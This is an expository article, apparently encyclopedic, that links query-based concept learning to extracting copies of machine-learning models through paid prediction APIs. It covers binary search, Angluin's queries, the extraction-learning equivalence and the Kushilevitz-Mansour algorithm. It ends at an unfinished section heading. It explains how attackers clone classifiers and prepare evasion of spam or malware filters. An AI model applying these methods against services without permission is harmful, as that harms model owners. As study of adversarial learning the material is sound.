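# Model Extraction, Concept Learning with Membership Queries, and Classifier Evasion

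## Learning a concept by asking for labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, the way a spam filter sorts email into junk and legitimate mail. Many classifiers let outsiders submit an input and see its label but not inspect the program. Some people who query such a classifier want to learn the rule that determines the labels. Others want to build a working copy, which security researchers call model extraction. Others need only a single input that serves their purpose and that the classifier fails to catch, which is called evasion. Each aim has its own literature and definition of success, although algorithms developed for one have been used for others. The theory of learning from queries is the oldest of the three. It took shape in the 1980s, and researchers on extraction and evasion use much of its vocabulary.

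### Concepts, hypotheses and oracles

A concept is a yes/no function on a set X of possible inputs, such as all strings of 20 bits or all points on a line. Learning theorists use the term interchangeably for the function and for the subset of X that gets a yes. The learner does not know the hidden concept c but knows a concept class C that contains it, such as all rules of the form "yes above some cutoff". The learner outputs a hypothesis h, another yes/no function on X, which should match c exactly or nearly.

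The learner gets information about c from an oracle, which is anything that answers the learner's questions. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the learner two routines. One returns random positive examples of the concept at their natural frequencies. The other takes an input the learner chooses and returns 1 or 0. Valiant suggested that a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system could serve as the second routine.

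Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, sorted the possible questions into six types, and two of them carry most of the later theory. A membership query names one input x and receives c(x); the name comes from the subset picture, since the question is whether x belongs to the set. An equivalence query proposes a whole hypothesis and receives either "correct" or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. The learner may assume nothing about which counterexample comes back, so a method has to work even with the least helpful ones. (The other four types ask whether the proposed set lies inside the hidden one, contains it, misses it entirely, or covers all of X together with it.)

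Angluin uses poker as an example, where the concept is all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents two particular hands, such as a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and is told that the first does not beat the second. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule, such as "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value", and is given two hands that the rule misjudges.

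### Exact learning and what it costs

An exact learner must stop and output one hypothesis, which must equal c on every input in X. Its query complexity is the number of queries it needs in the worst case.

Angluin notes that a membership query returns one bit. Therefore, k answers can distinguish at most 2^k concepts, and identifying one concept among N takes at least log2 N queries. The number needed can be much larger than this lower bound. Suppose the hidden concept contains exactly one 20-bit string. There are 1,048,576 candidates, so the lower bound is 20 queries. If the oracle answers no as long as more than one candidate remains, each answer rules out only one string, and the learner needs 1,048,575 queries.

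Allowing richer inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) traces this kind of problem back to Robert Dorfman's 1943 paper, which proposed screening army recruits for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples. A pooled test is a membership query: the input is a set of recruits, and the answer is yes if anyone in it is infected. With one infected recruit among 1,024, testing recruits one at a time can take 1,023 tests, while halving the pool each time takes 10. Both methods start with the same number of candidates, but halving takes fewer tests because each pooled test splits the remaining candidates evenly.

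The number of queries needed also depends on which hypotheses the learner may propose. A proper learner may propose only members of C, while an improper learner may use a larger class. In the 20-bit problem, equivalence queries give a proper learner little help, because the counterexample to a wrong proposal {x} can be x itself, which rules out only that candidate. An improper learner can propose the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the hidden string, so one query is enough. This is a special case of Angluin's majority-vote strategy, in which the learner proposes the set of inputs that belong to more than half of the remaining concepts. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of those concepts, so log2 N equivalence queries are enough for N concepts.

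An algorithm that makes few queries can still take a long time to run. Majority vote, carried out directly, requires a list of every surviving concept, which is infeasible for most classes of interest. This is why Bshouty counts queries separately from running time, memory and random bits. Allowing improper hypotheses can save time as well as queries. For example, Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, explains that no fast algorithm can learn formulas that are an OR of three ANDs from random examples and also write its answer in that form, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation fails. Yet every such formula can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with at most three literals each, and a fast algorithm can learn that larger class, which is enough for someone who only wants correct predictions.

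Some classes remain infeasible to learn even with membership queries. Valiant observed that if an encryption scheme is secure against an attacker who can look up the encoding of any chosen message, then its encoding function is easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, later proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn general Boolean formulas, or several other natural classes, with membership queries. These classes are hard to learn because of the computing time required, since the answers to the queries may well contain enough information to identify the concept.

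### Probably approximately correct learning

Exactness on every conceivable input is a severe demand, and Valiant's other contribution was a way to relax it. Let D be a probability distribution over X, unknown to the learner, which describes how often each input turns up. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the concept on an input drawn from D:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

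An algorithm learns the class C in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense if, for every concept in C, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The accuracy parameter ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and the confidence parameter δ allows for the chance that the random examples are unrepresentative. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 runs in 100 should yield a hypothesis that errs on no more than one input in a thousand. Valiant's original definition used a single number for both bounds and allowed only one kind of mistake, answering no when the correct answer is yes, but the two-parameter version became standard.

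The definition describes the realizable case, in which the hidden function lies in C and the answers contain no errors. When either condition fails, theorists use agnostic learning, where the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest error that any member of the class achieves. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) draws the same distinction. When the oracle is a deterministic trained model, noise in the answers mostly disappears, because the learner is trying to reproduce the model, mistakes included. A spam filter may misclassify many emails, but its answers still show exactly how it classifies them. The hidden function may still lie outside C, for example if the learner assumes that the filter's boundary is straight when it is crooked.

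### A threshold on a line

The simplest interesting class of concepts shows how much a learner can gain by choosing its inputs. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, and let each concept have a cutoff w, so that x is labeled "yes" if x ≥ w and "no" otherwise. The learner wants to find w to within ε.

With membership queries, the learner can find w by binary search. Suppose w = 0.37. The learner asks about 0.5 and gets a yes, so w lies between 0 and 0.5. It asks about 0.25 and gets a no, so w lies between 0.25 and 0.5. It asks about 0.375 and gets a yes, so w lies between 0.25 and 0.375. Each answer halves the interval, so its width after k queries is 2^−k, and about log2(1/ε) queries reduce the width to ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 10 queries, since 2^10 = 1,024.

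If the learner cannot choose its examples and they instead arrive uniformly at random over the interval, it places the cutoff at the smallest positive example so far. The guess is off by more than ε only if no example has landed between w and w + ε. One example misses that stretch with probability 1 − ε, and m independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.05, the two methods compare as follows.

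| Precision ε | Membership queries | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2,996 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 2,995,733 |

Any learner that relies on random examples needs a number of them that grows at least as fast as 1/ε. Gourdeau gives the general lower bound, on the order of d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ) examples, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1 because a single point can get either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no".

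The comparison is imperfect because binary search finds w to within a distance, while PAC error is a probability. If nearly all real inputs fall in the last thousandth of the line, ten queries can leave a hypothesis that is wrong about most of them. In Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, the learner avoids this problem by drawing some 3,000 unlabelled inputs from D, sorting them, and running the binary search along the sorted list, which takes 12 labels. The learner still needs on the order of 1/ε inputs from D, but it doesn't need labels for most of them.

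Thresholds are also an easy case. Dasgupta compares them with intervals, concepts that label inputs positive between two points and negative elsewhere. Suppose the line is cut into 1,000 slices of equal probability and the hidden interval is one of them. Each negative label eliminates only one slice, so the learner may need on the order of 1/ε queries to find a positive input. Once it has one, two binary searches find the ends of the interval with about ten queries each. The number of queries needed within this single class therefore ranges from the order of log(1/ε) to 1/ε, depending on how much of the line the hidden interval covers, and a learner that starts with a positive input needs only the binary searches.

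Binary search also cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the first reply in the example above had been a mistaken no, the search would have moved to the right half and closed in on 0.5, and no later reply would have revealed the mistake. Repeating each query and taking the majority answer helps when errors are independent across replies, but not when the same input always gets the same wrong label.

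### When the interface offers only labels

Membership queries once seemed the unrealistic part of the theory. Angluin pointed out that a program learning to recognise tumours would have to synthesise X-rays for an expert to judge. Gourdeau recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang with handwritten characters, in which the synthesised queries were often meaningless to the people labelling them. An automated oracle can label even meaningless inputs, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat extraction as query synthesis, the form of active learning in which the learner may construct any input.

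No deployed spam filter answers equivalence queries, which would require it to accept a proposed copy of itself and return an email that the copy classifies differently. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) write in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* that many practical systems can answer membership queries, but answering equivalence queries is almost always infeasible. This would be a serious loss, since some exact algorithms need counterexamples. Angluin proved that for one family of simple formulas, learning without counterexamples raises the number of queries from polynomial to exponential.

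If approximate correctness is enough, random examples can stand in. When the exact algorithm wants to make its i-th equivalence query, the learner instead draws a batch of inputs from D, obtains their labels, and compares them with the current hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and the algorithm carries on as if an equivalence oracle had supplied it. If the whole batch agrees, the learner stops and outputs the hypothesis. Angluin's batch size is

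q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

The reasoning is the same as for the threshold. A hypothesis with error above ε survives q_i random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i), and the formula for q_i keeps this probability at or below δ/2^i. Over all rounds, these bounds add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, so the chance of ever accepting a bad hypothesis is at most δ. The batches must grow because the learner does not know in advance how many rounds there will be.

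For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first batch has 3,689 inputs and the tenth has 9,928. Ten rounds need at most about 68,000 labels, and fewer if counterexamples turn up early. *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (2023) puts the number of labels needed to convert an exact algorithm with Q queries on the order of (Q/ε) ln(Q/δ). The random checks can easily outnumber the chosen queries, but labels from a machine are cheap. 68,000 labels cost $6.80 at the $0.0001 per online prediction that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for Amazon's service.

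The learner draws each input in these batches and labels it with a membership query, so it needs no second oracle for the labels. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) builds its substitute for an equivalence oracle this way. Any algorithm designed for both query types can therefore run with only an interface that returns bare labels and a source of inputs from D, but its guarantee becomes approximate instead of exact.

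The usefulness of that guarantee depends on the learner's goal. For the earlier concept that accepts only one 20-bit string, Angluin shows that about 34,000 random examples suffice for PAC learning with the same ε and δ, while exact learning takes more than a million queries. But if the hidden string never appears in the sample, the learner can name any other string that did not appear and still satisfy the PAC definition, because both strings are too rare to push the error above ε. The resulting copy agrees with the original on practically all traffic but rejects the one string that the original accepts.

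## Model extraction stated as a learning problem

A definition of model extraction has to specify what counts as a good enough copy, which depends on what the copy is for. A copy that agrees with the original on practically all traffic may be all a thief wants but useless to someone who needs the one input on which the two differ. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the attack and measured it on real services. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then wrote a formal definition that one can compare line by line with the definitions of learning theory.

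### The attacker's position

Tramèr and colleagues considered the prediction services that Amazon, Google, BigML and others offered at the time. A customer uploads data, the service trains a model on it, and users pay for each prediction. The attacker is a user who can send inputs to the model, a function f, and read the outputs, but cannot see its parameters or training data. The attacker uses these outputs to compute a copy, f̂, with as few queries as possible. The attacker may want to stop paying for predictions, learn something about private training data, or find inputs that a spam or malware detector misses.

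The attacker may or may not know what type of model is on the server. Tramèr and colleagues mostly study proper extraction, which is the same as proper learning. The attacker believes that f belongs to some class and looks for a copy in that class.

They also separate direct queries from indirect ones. In a direct query, the attacker supplies the list of numbers that the model works on. In an indirect query, the attacker supplies a raw input, such as an email, and the server computes the numbers. With direct queries, an algorithm can query a list that no email would produce. With indirect queries, the hidden function is the whole pipeline from raw input to label, and the attacker has to learn it on the set of raw inputs.

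Tramèr and colleagues measure the quality of a copy in two ways. The test error is the fraction of inputs in a test set on which the copy and the hidden model give different labels:

R_test(f, f̂) = (number of test inputs x with f(x) ≠ f̂(x)) / (number of test inputs).

The uniform error R_unif is the same fraction for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. Both errors compare the copy with the hidden model, regardless of the correct answers. In PAC learning terms, each estimates err(f̂) with the hidden model as the concept. The distribution D is uniform for R_unif and that of ordinary traffic for the other error.

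A copy's rate of agreement with the original can differ between test inputs and uniformly sampled inputs. When Tramèr and colleagues copied small neural networks from labels alone, using an average of 108,200 queries per network, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniformly sampled ones. They saw the same pattern with multiclass regression models and suggest that test inputs tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, where a slightly misplaced boundary doesn't change the predicted label.

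Neither measure can prove that a copy is exact. Tramèr and colleagues estimate uniform error from 10,000 random inputs. A copy that differed from the original on 0.03% of the input space would still agree with it on all 10,000 about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is about 0.05.

### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction through an experiment with an attacker and a server. Before it starts, they fix a concept class F, an error function Err, a tolerance ε and a budget of q queries. The server holds one function f* from F. The experiment has three steps.

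1. The attacker receives a description of F.
2. The attacker sends up to q inputs, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, and the server returns f*(x) for each input x.
3. The attacker outputs a function f̂. The result of the experiment is 1 if Err(f̂) ≤ ε and 0 otherwise.

An attacker implements an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ against F if, for every f* in F,

Pr[result = 1] ≥ γ.

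The probability covers only the attacker's own random choices.

The earlier binary search for a cutoff is a 0.001-extraction attack of complexity 10 and confidence 1, where F is the set of thresholds and Err is the distance between the true and guessed cutoffs.

The attack must work for every f* in F, so this is a worst-case definition, as in exact learning. Experiments cannot show that an attack meets it. Tramèr and colleagues report averages over models they trained on particular data sets, which are good evidence about models of that kind but do not show how well the same attacks would work on the hardest model in the class. The definition also does not limit computing time, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the price of queries to be the attacker's main expense.

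The definition leaves the error function open, and the choice affects what a small error guarantees. For functions on bit strings, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the uniform error. For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, they use the distance between the two weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. At a distance of 0.0001, the two boundaries meet at an angle of about 0.0001 radians, and if inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the classifiers disagree on about 3 inputs in 100,000. But as with thresholds, the classifiers would disagree on every real input if all real inputs fell between the two boundaries.

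An attacker who knows nothing about ordinary traffic therefore cannot guarantee low error on it. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a related result by Eisenberg and Rivest, that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples PAC learning requires. Random examples provide information about where inputs fall as well as their labels, while constructed queries provide only labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume an attacker with no knowledge of D, so they measure success without reference to D.

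### From learner to attacker and back

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define a query-synthesis learner in nearly the same words. For a fixed error measure and every f* in F, the learner must use q(ε, δ) membership queries to output a hypothesis that has error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Their Observation 1 is that any such learner yields an ε-extraction attack with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ.

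In the proof, the attacker runs the learner and sends its queries to the server. The attacker can carry out every step because the learner chooses its own inputs and uses no samples from D. The server answers each query with f*(x), as the learner's oracle would. The learner's output therefore has the same distribution as it would with the oracle, so its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

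Observation 1 runs in one direction only, from learners to attacks. Later in the paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues call extraction from a label-only server equivalent to query-synthesis learning, which also requires the converse. The converse holds, and the argument is just as short. Suppose that for every ε and δ there is an ε-extraction attack against F with confidence 1 − δ. To build a learner for a given ε and δ, take the attack for tolerance ε/2 and confidence 1 − δ, pass each of its queries to the oracle, and output whatever the attack outputs. The oracle's answers are those the server would have given, so the error is at most ε/2, and hence below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Halving ε is needed only because the learner's error must be strictly below ε, while the attacker's may equal it.)

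When the attacker sees only labels, the model class is known, and the error measure is the same, extraction and learning are therefore the same problem. Lower bounds carry over as well as algorithms, so if every learner needs at least N queries, every attacker does too. Extraction and learning differ only if one of these assumptions changes.

Not knowing the model class changes the problem only slightly. Tramèr and colleagues did not know every detail of Amazon's models, so they used "extract-and-test", in which the attacker guesses a model type, runs the attack for that type, and checks the copy against held-back answers. The attacker can reuse the same answers for every guess. The class to be learned is now the union of all the candidates. Suppose the attack for the right candidate recovers the model exactly, so that the attacker can discard any copy that fails a single check. The attacker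 then needs (1/ε) ln(k/δ) random checks to rule out bad copies from k candidates, or 5,299 for ten candidates with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

### The two differences named in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues themselves describe extraction as a kind of learning with membership queries, and they name two ways in which their setting differs from the theory. One difference is conceptual. Learning theorists use oracles and concepts to formalise learning from data, whereas an extraction attacker is illicitly trying to determine a real function behind an interface.

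This difference does not change any theorem, because neither definition mentions permission and the two proofs above hold whether or not the model's owner approves. Learning theorists also considered unwelcome learners from the start, since Valiant's argument from encryption concerns an attacker who queries a secret function. Researchers were extracting models with the owner's consent well before 2016. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes work from 1996 in which Craven and Shavlik queried a trained neural network to build a decision tree that people could read, and work from 2006 in which Buciluǎ and colleagues compressed large collections of models into small ones. An attacker could use the same procedures, which Settles treats as active learning in which the oracle is another model.

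The attacker's lack of permission affects which theorems matter and to whom. Someone who sells predictions will welcome a proof that a class needs exponentially many queries, which would disappoint someone trying to learn it. An unwilling owner may also charge more, cut off a suspicious user or return false labels. Each of these changes the query budget or the oracle, so a theorist can include it in the definition without deciding whether the extraction is legitimate.

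The other difference is that real interfaces reveal more than labels. Most of the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined also returned confidence values, the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible labels, and some accepted inputs with features left blank. This difference does change theorems, because the bound of log2 N queries for N concepts assumes that each answer carries one bit. A confidence value carries many bits, enough for an attacker to recover some models by solving equations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore restrict their definition to servers that return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues note that removing the extra information returns extraction to the membership-query setting.

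### Human and machine oracles

A machine oracle removes the difficulty that Baum and Lang met when people had to label their synthesised characters. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm would typically ask about a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered inconsistently. The paper explains that this problem is not specific to those images. An efficient query algorithm, like binary search, homes in on the boundary of the concept, and psychology studies find that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a boundary lies.

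Queries of this kind had worked when a machine supplied the labels. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang used randomly generated neural networks as the functions to be learned. Standard training on random examples got stuck on the larger networks, and after 150 hours of computing the trained networks fit only 90% of the training data. Baum had proved that a learner with queries could learn networks with up to four hidden units, and in the tests the query method also learned far more complicated functions.

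Many learning theorists responded to the human experiment by changing the theory. According to *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015), the most common response was to drop invented inputs and have the learner choose from real unlabelled ones. Angluin and colleagues instead let the oracle answer "I don't know" on a limited set of inputs or, in a harsher version, answer wrongly on them. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi and Feldman, 2012) kept invented inputs but required each to be close to a real example. If inputs have n bits, the learner may change only on the order of log n bits of a real example.

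An attacker who queries a server needs none of these repairs. People hesitate over the blur because there may be no correct answer to whether it is a 5, but the attacker only wants to learn what the classifier outputs. If the classifier is deterministic, its outputs are therefore error-free answers to the attacker's queries, even at the boundary, where efficient algorithms most depend on them.

The oracle can be a laboratory experiment instead of a trained model. Settles describes a robot that grew yeast mutants in chemical mixtures chosen by a learning algorithm, where the label was whether the yeast thrived. Choosing experiments this way cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with choosing at random.

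The models with omissions and errors may still be useful for extraction. Angluin and colleagues assume that an adversary chooses which inputs get wrong answers, and that repeating a query always returns the same wrong answer. They meant this as a pessimistic model of human labellers, but it would also describe an owner who deliberately mislabels certain inputs.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

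So far we have judged a copy by whether it matches the hidden model, but many attackers would prefer one that gives correct answers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish three goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

- **Functional equivalence:** f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.
- **Fidelity:** the probability that f̂(x) and f(x) are the same label, for x drawn from a chosen distribution, should be as high as possible.
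- **Task accuracy:** the probability that f̂(x) is the correct label, for x drawn from the distribution of the task, should be as high as possible.

A filter with a single cutoff shows how the goals differ. Suppose emails have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those that score 0.5 or more are spam. The hidden filter blocks only those that score 0.8 or more, so it is wrong about the 30% of emails that score between 0.5 and 0.8. Three possible copies of the filter compare as follows.

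| Copy's cutoff | Task accuracy | Fidelity to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.79 | 71% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 100% |

The copy with cutoff 0.5 classifies every email correctly, so it is the best one for filtering spam, but it predicts the filter's decisions less accurately than the other copies do. A spammer who relied on it would conclude that an email scoring 0.6 would be blocked, when the filter would let it through. An attacker who knew that the filter uses a threshold, and learned only from its answers, would end up with a cutoff near 0.8. To reach 0.5, the attacker would need another source of information, such as correctly labelled emails.

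With two labels, the copy and the original disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the original is right with probability a and the copy with probability b, fidelity is therefore at most 1 − |a − b|. For example, a copy that is right 95% of the time can agree with an original that is right 80% of the time on at most 85% of inputs. This conflict between accuracy and fidelity nearly disappears when the original is very accurate. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries to attack a classifier of house-number digits that was 97.36% accurate, and obtained a copy with 97.07% accuracy and 97.61% fidelity.

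The attacker's motive determines which goal to choose. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. An attacker who steals a model wants free predictions and should aim for accuracy. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a later attack on the original, so the copy should reproduce the original's mistakes.

Of the three goals, functional equivalence is exact learning, and fidelity is PAC accuracy with the hidden model as the concept, so the equivalence between learners and attackers covers both. It does not cover task accuracy, where the concept to be learned is the correct labelling and the server is only a fallible source of information about it. The old objection to invented inputs then partly applies again, because the server's label for a blur between a 5 and a 7 shows how the server behaves but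 does little to help a copy read real digits. Jagielski and colleagues therefore give their learning-based attacker natural, unlabelled images.

Even a functionally equivalent copy may not have the same weights as the original model. Many neural networks are built from units that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and offset going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every output of the network unchanged, so no number of queries can reveal which version is on the server. Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two given networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless a widely held conjecture is false. An attacker could therefore extract a functionally equivalent model and have no practical way to confirm it.

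Fidelity also depends on the distribution of inputs chosen to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a copy can match the original when the attacker knows everything about how the owner trained it. They repeatedly trained networks to classify pictures of clothing, using the same data, procedure, random starting weights and order of examples, so that the runs differed only through tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic. Agreement was 93.7% on test images, 73.6% on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make a classifier err) and 65.7% on uniformly random inputs. An attacker who plans to search a copy for inputs that fool the original depends on agreement on adversarial examples, where about a quarter of the labels differed even with this unrealistic level of knowledge.

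## Query-learning algorithms and hardness results read as results about extraction

Extracting a model from a server that returns only labels is the same problem as learning from membership queries, so decades of theorems about learners also apply to attackers. Some provide algorithms that copy every model in a class, and others prove that no fast algorithm can. The algorithms matter more to a model's owner, because they work on whichever model in the class is on the server, while a hardness proof for the whole class doesn't rule out that this particular model is easy to copy.

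### How many answers any copy needs

The counting bound of log2 N queries for exactly identifying one of N models holds however much computing power the attacker has. If the class contains every yes/no function on n bits, N is 2^(2^n) and the attacker must query all 2^n inputs. Anyone who extracts a model exactly with fewer queries relies on prior knowledge of what the model can be.

Decision trees show how much such knowledge can reduce the number of queries. A decision tree classifies an input by a chain of tests, each on one feature, that ends at a leaf holding the label. Suppose there are n yes/no features and no chain has more than d tests. A rough lower bound comes from counting only the trees that test the same d − 1 features in the top levels and then, at each of the 2^(d−1) nodes below, test one of the other n − d + 1 features and output its value. Every choice of bottom features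 gives a different function, so exact extraction takes at least 2^(d−1) log2(n − d + 1) queries. With 1,000 features and depth 5, this bound is 160 queries, compared with 2^1,000 for an arbitrary function. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, state the bound as on the order of 2^d log n.

The bound grows quickly with depth. A tree of depth 20 can accept a single 20-bit string and reject all others, so extracting such trees exactly takes over a million queries, as it did for the one-string concepts earlier. An attacker who wants to use few queries on deep trees has to settle for an approximate copy.

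### Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for decision trees

*Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993) gives an algorithm that finds such a copy. The algorithm expresses the hidden function as a weighted sum of simple functions and looks for the few large weights.

Write each bit of the input, and the label, as +1 or −1. For a set S of features, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1. Every yes/no function f on n bits has exactly one expansion of the form

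f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs, which equals 2 Pr[f(x) = χ_S(x)] − 1. A coefficient of 1 means that f always agrees with the parity, and 0 means that they agree half the time. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² of them can have absolute value θ or more.

Take a function of three bits that outputs x₁ when x₃ is +1 and x₂ when x₃ is −1. It is a decision tree with x₃ at the root, and its expansion is

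f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃.

Four of the eight coefficients are ½ or −½, and the rest are zero. An attacker who sees only labels does not know which four are nonzero. The attacker can easily estimate any one coefficient by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over random inputs, but with 100 features there are 2^100 coefficients to try.

The algorithm avoids trying them all by deciding on one feature at a time. It first splits the sets into those that contain x₁ and those that don't, then splits each group by x₂, and so on. The weight of a group is the sum of the squared coefficients in it. A group whose weight is below θ² cannot contain a coefficient of size θ, so the algorithm can discard it unopened. In the example, the first split leaves two groups of weight ½, and the second gives these four:

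| Features chosen so far | Sets in the group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| neither x₁ nor x₂ | ∅, {x₃} | 0 |
| x₁ only | {x₁}, {x₁, x₃} | ½ |
| x₂ only | {x₂}, {x₂, x₃} | ½ |
| x₁ and x₂ | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 0 |

The algorithm drops the groups of weight zero and splits the other two by x₃, which leaves exactly the four sets in the expansion.

The attacker has to estimate each group's weight without knowing the coefficients in it. Lecture notes by Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Lecture 18*, give the method. Suppose the algorithm has decided on the first k features and chosen the subset S₁ of them. The attacker draws random values x for the remaining features and two independent random settings y and y′ of the first k, queries both combined inputs, and computes

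f(y, x) χ_S₁(y) · f(y′, x) χ_S₁(y′).

The average of this product over many draws is the group's weight. For the group "x₁ only", the product is always 1 when x₃ is +1, because f then equals x₁. When x₃ is −1, the product averages zero, so the overall average is ½, as in the table.

This step needs membership queries, because the two inputs must agree on every feature after the first k. Two random examples with 100 features agree on the last 50 with probability 2^−50. According to Rubinfeld and Peng, nobody knows how to find the large coefficients efficiently from uniform random examples alone.

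The algorithm estimates each group's weight to within ¼θ² and allows for that error by keeping groups whose estimated weight is at least ¾θ². Every surviving group then has a true weight of at least ½θ². The weights of the groups at each level add up to 1, so at most 2/θ² of them survive. With 100 features and θ = 0.1, that is at most 200 groups per level and 20,000 in all.

### Why small trees have few coefficients that matter

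If a function has no large coefficients, the search finds nothing. This cannot happen with a small decision tree. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*, explain that this is because every input reaches exactly one leaf. The tree is therefore the sum, over its leaves, of the leaf's label times a function that is 1 on the inputs reaching that leaf and 0 elsewhere. If a leaf lies behind k tests, its function has 2^k nonzero coefficients, each of size 2^−k, so their absolute values add up to 1. For a tree with m leaves, the absolute values of the coefficients therefore add up to at most m.

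*Notes for Lecture 9* (Trevisan and Etesami, 2005) uses this bound to finish the algorithm. The attacker finds every coefficient of size at least τ = ε/(2m), estimates each one, adds up the corresponding parities weighted by these estimates to get a function g, and outputs the sign of g(x) as the copy's label. Where the copy is wrong, g differs from f by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average of (f − g)². The missing coefficients contribute at most τm = ε/2 to that average, because each is smaller than τ and their sizes sum to at most m. The attacker makes the estimates accurate enough to contribute at most another ε/2.

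Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that an attacker can ε-extract Boolean decision trees with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε. The copy is a weighted vote of parities, so the attack does not give the attacker the owner's tree itself.

A polynomial number of queries can still be very expensive. Estimating a weight to within ¼θ² takes on the order of 1/θ⁴ pairs of queries. For a tree with 10 leaves and a 1% error, τ is 0.0005 and 1/τ⁴ is 1.6 × 10^13, which at Amazon's $0.0001 per prediction comes to more than a billion dollars for a single group. Later algorithms need far fewer queries. For exact learning of trees of depth d, Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon calculate that a deterministic version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm needs about 2^(18d) log n queries. Their own randomised algorithm needs about 2^(2d) + 2^d log n, ignoring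 factors polynomial in d. It sorts the features into random groups, gives all features in a group the same value, and learns the tree as a function of the groups. For each group that affects the output, it then finds the one relevant feature with about log n more queries.

These results don't fully cover the decision trees that prediction services host. Those trees test numerical features, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds some cutoff, and may have many possible labels. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm works on strings of bits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that it extends to features with k possible values and to numerical outputs, but a continuous feature has no finite list of values, and rounding it to a grid loses any cutoff between grid points. The guarantee also applies to uniformly random inputs, which may not resemble real applicants. For practical trees, Chandrasekaran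 and colleagues therefore used a different method, which goes through a pool of unlabelled inputs and flips a biased coin to decide whether to query each one. Tramèr and colleagues had already copied commercial trees using the leaf identifiers that some services returned.

### Other distributions and larger formulas

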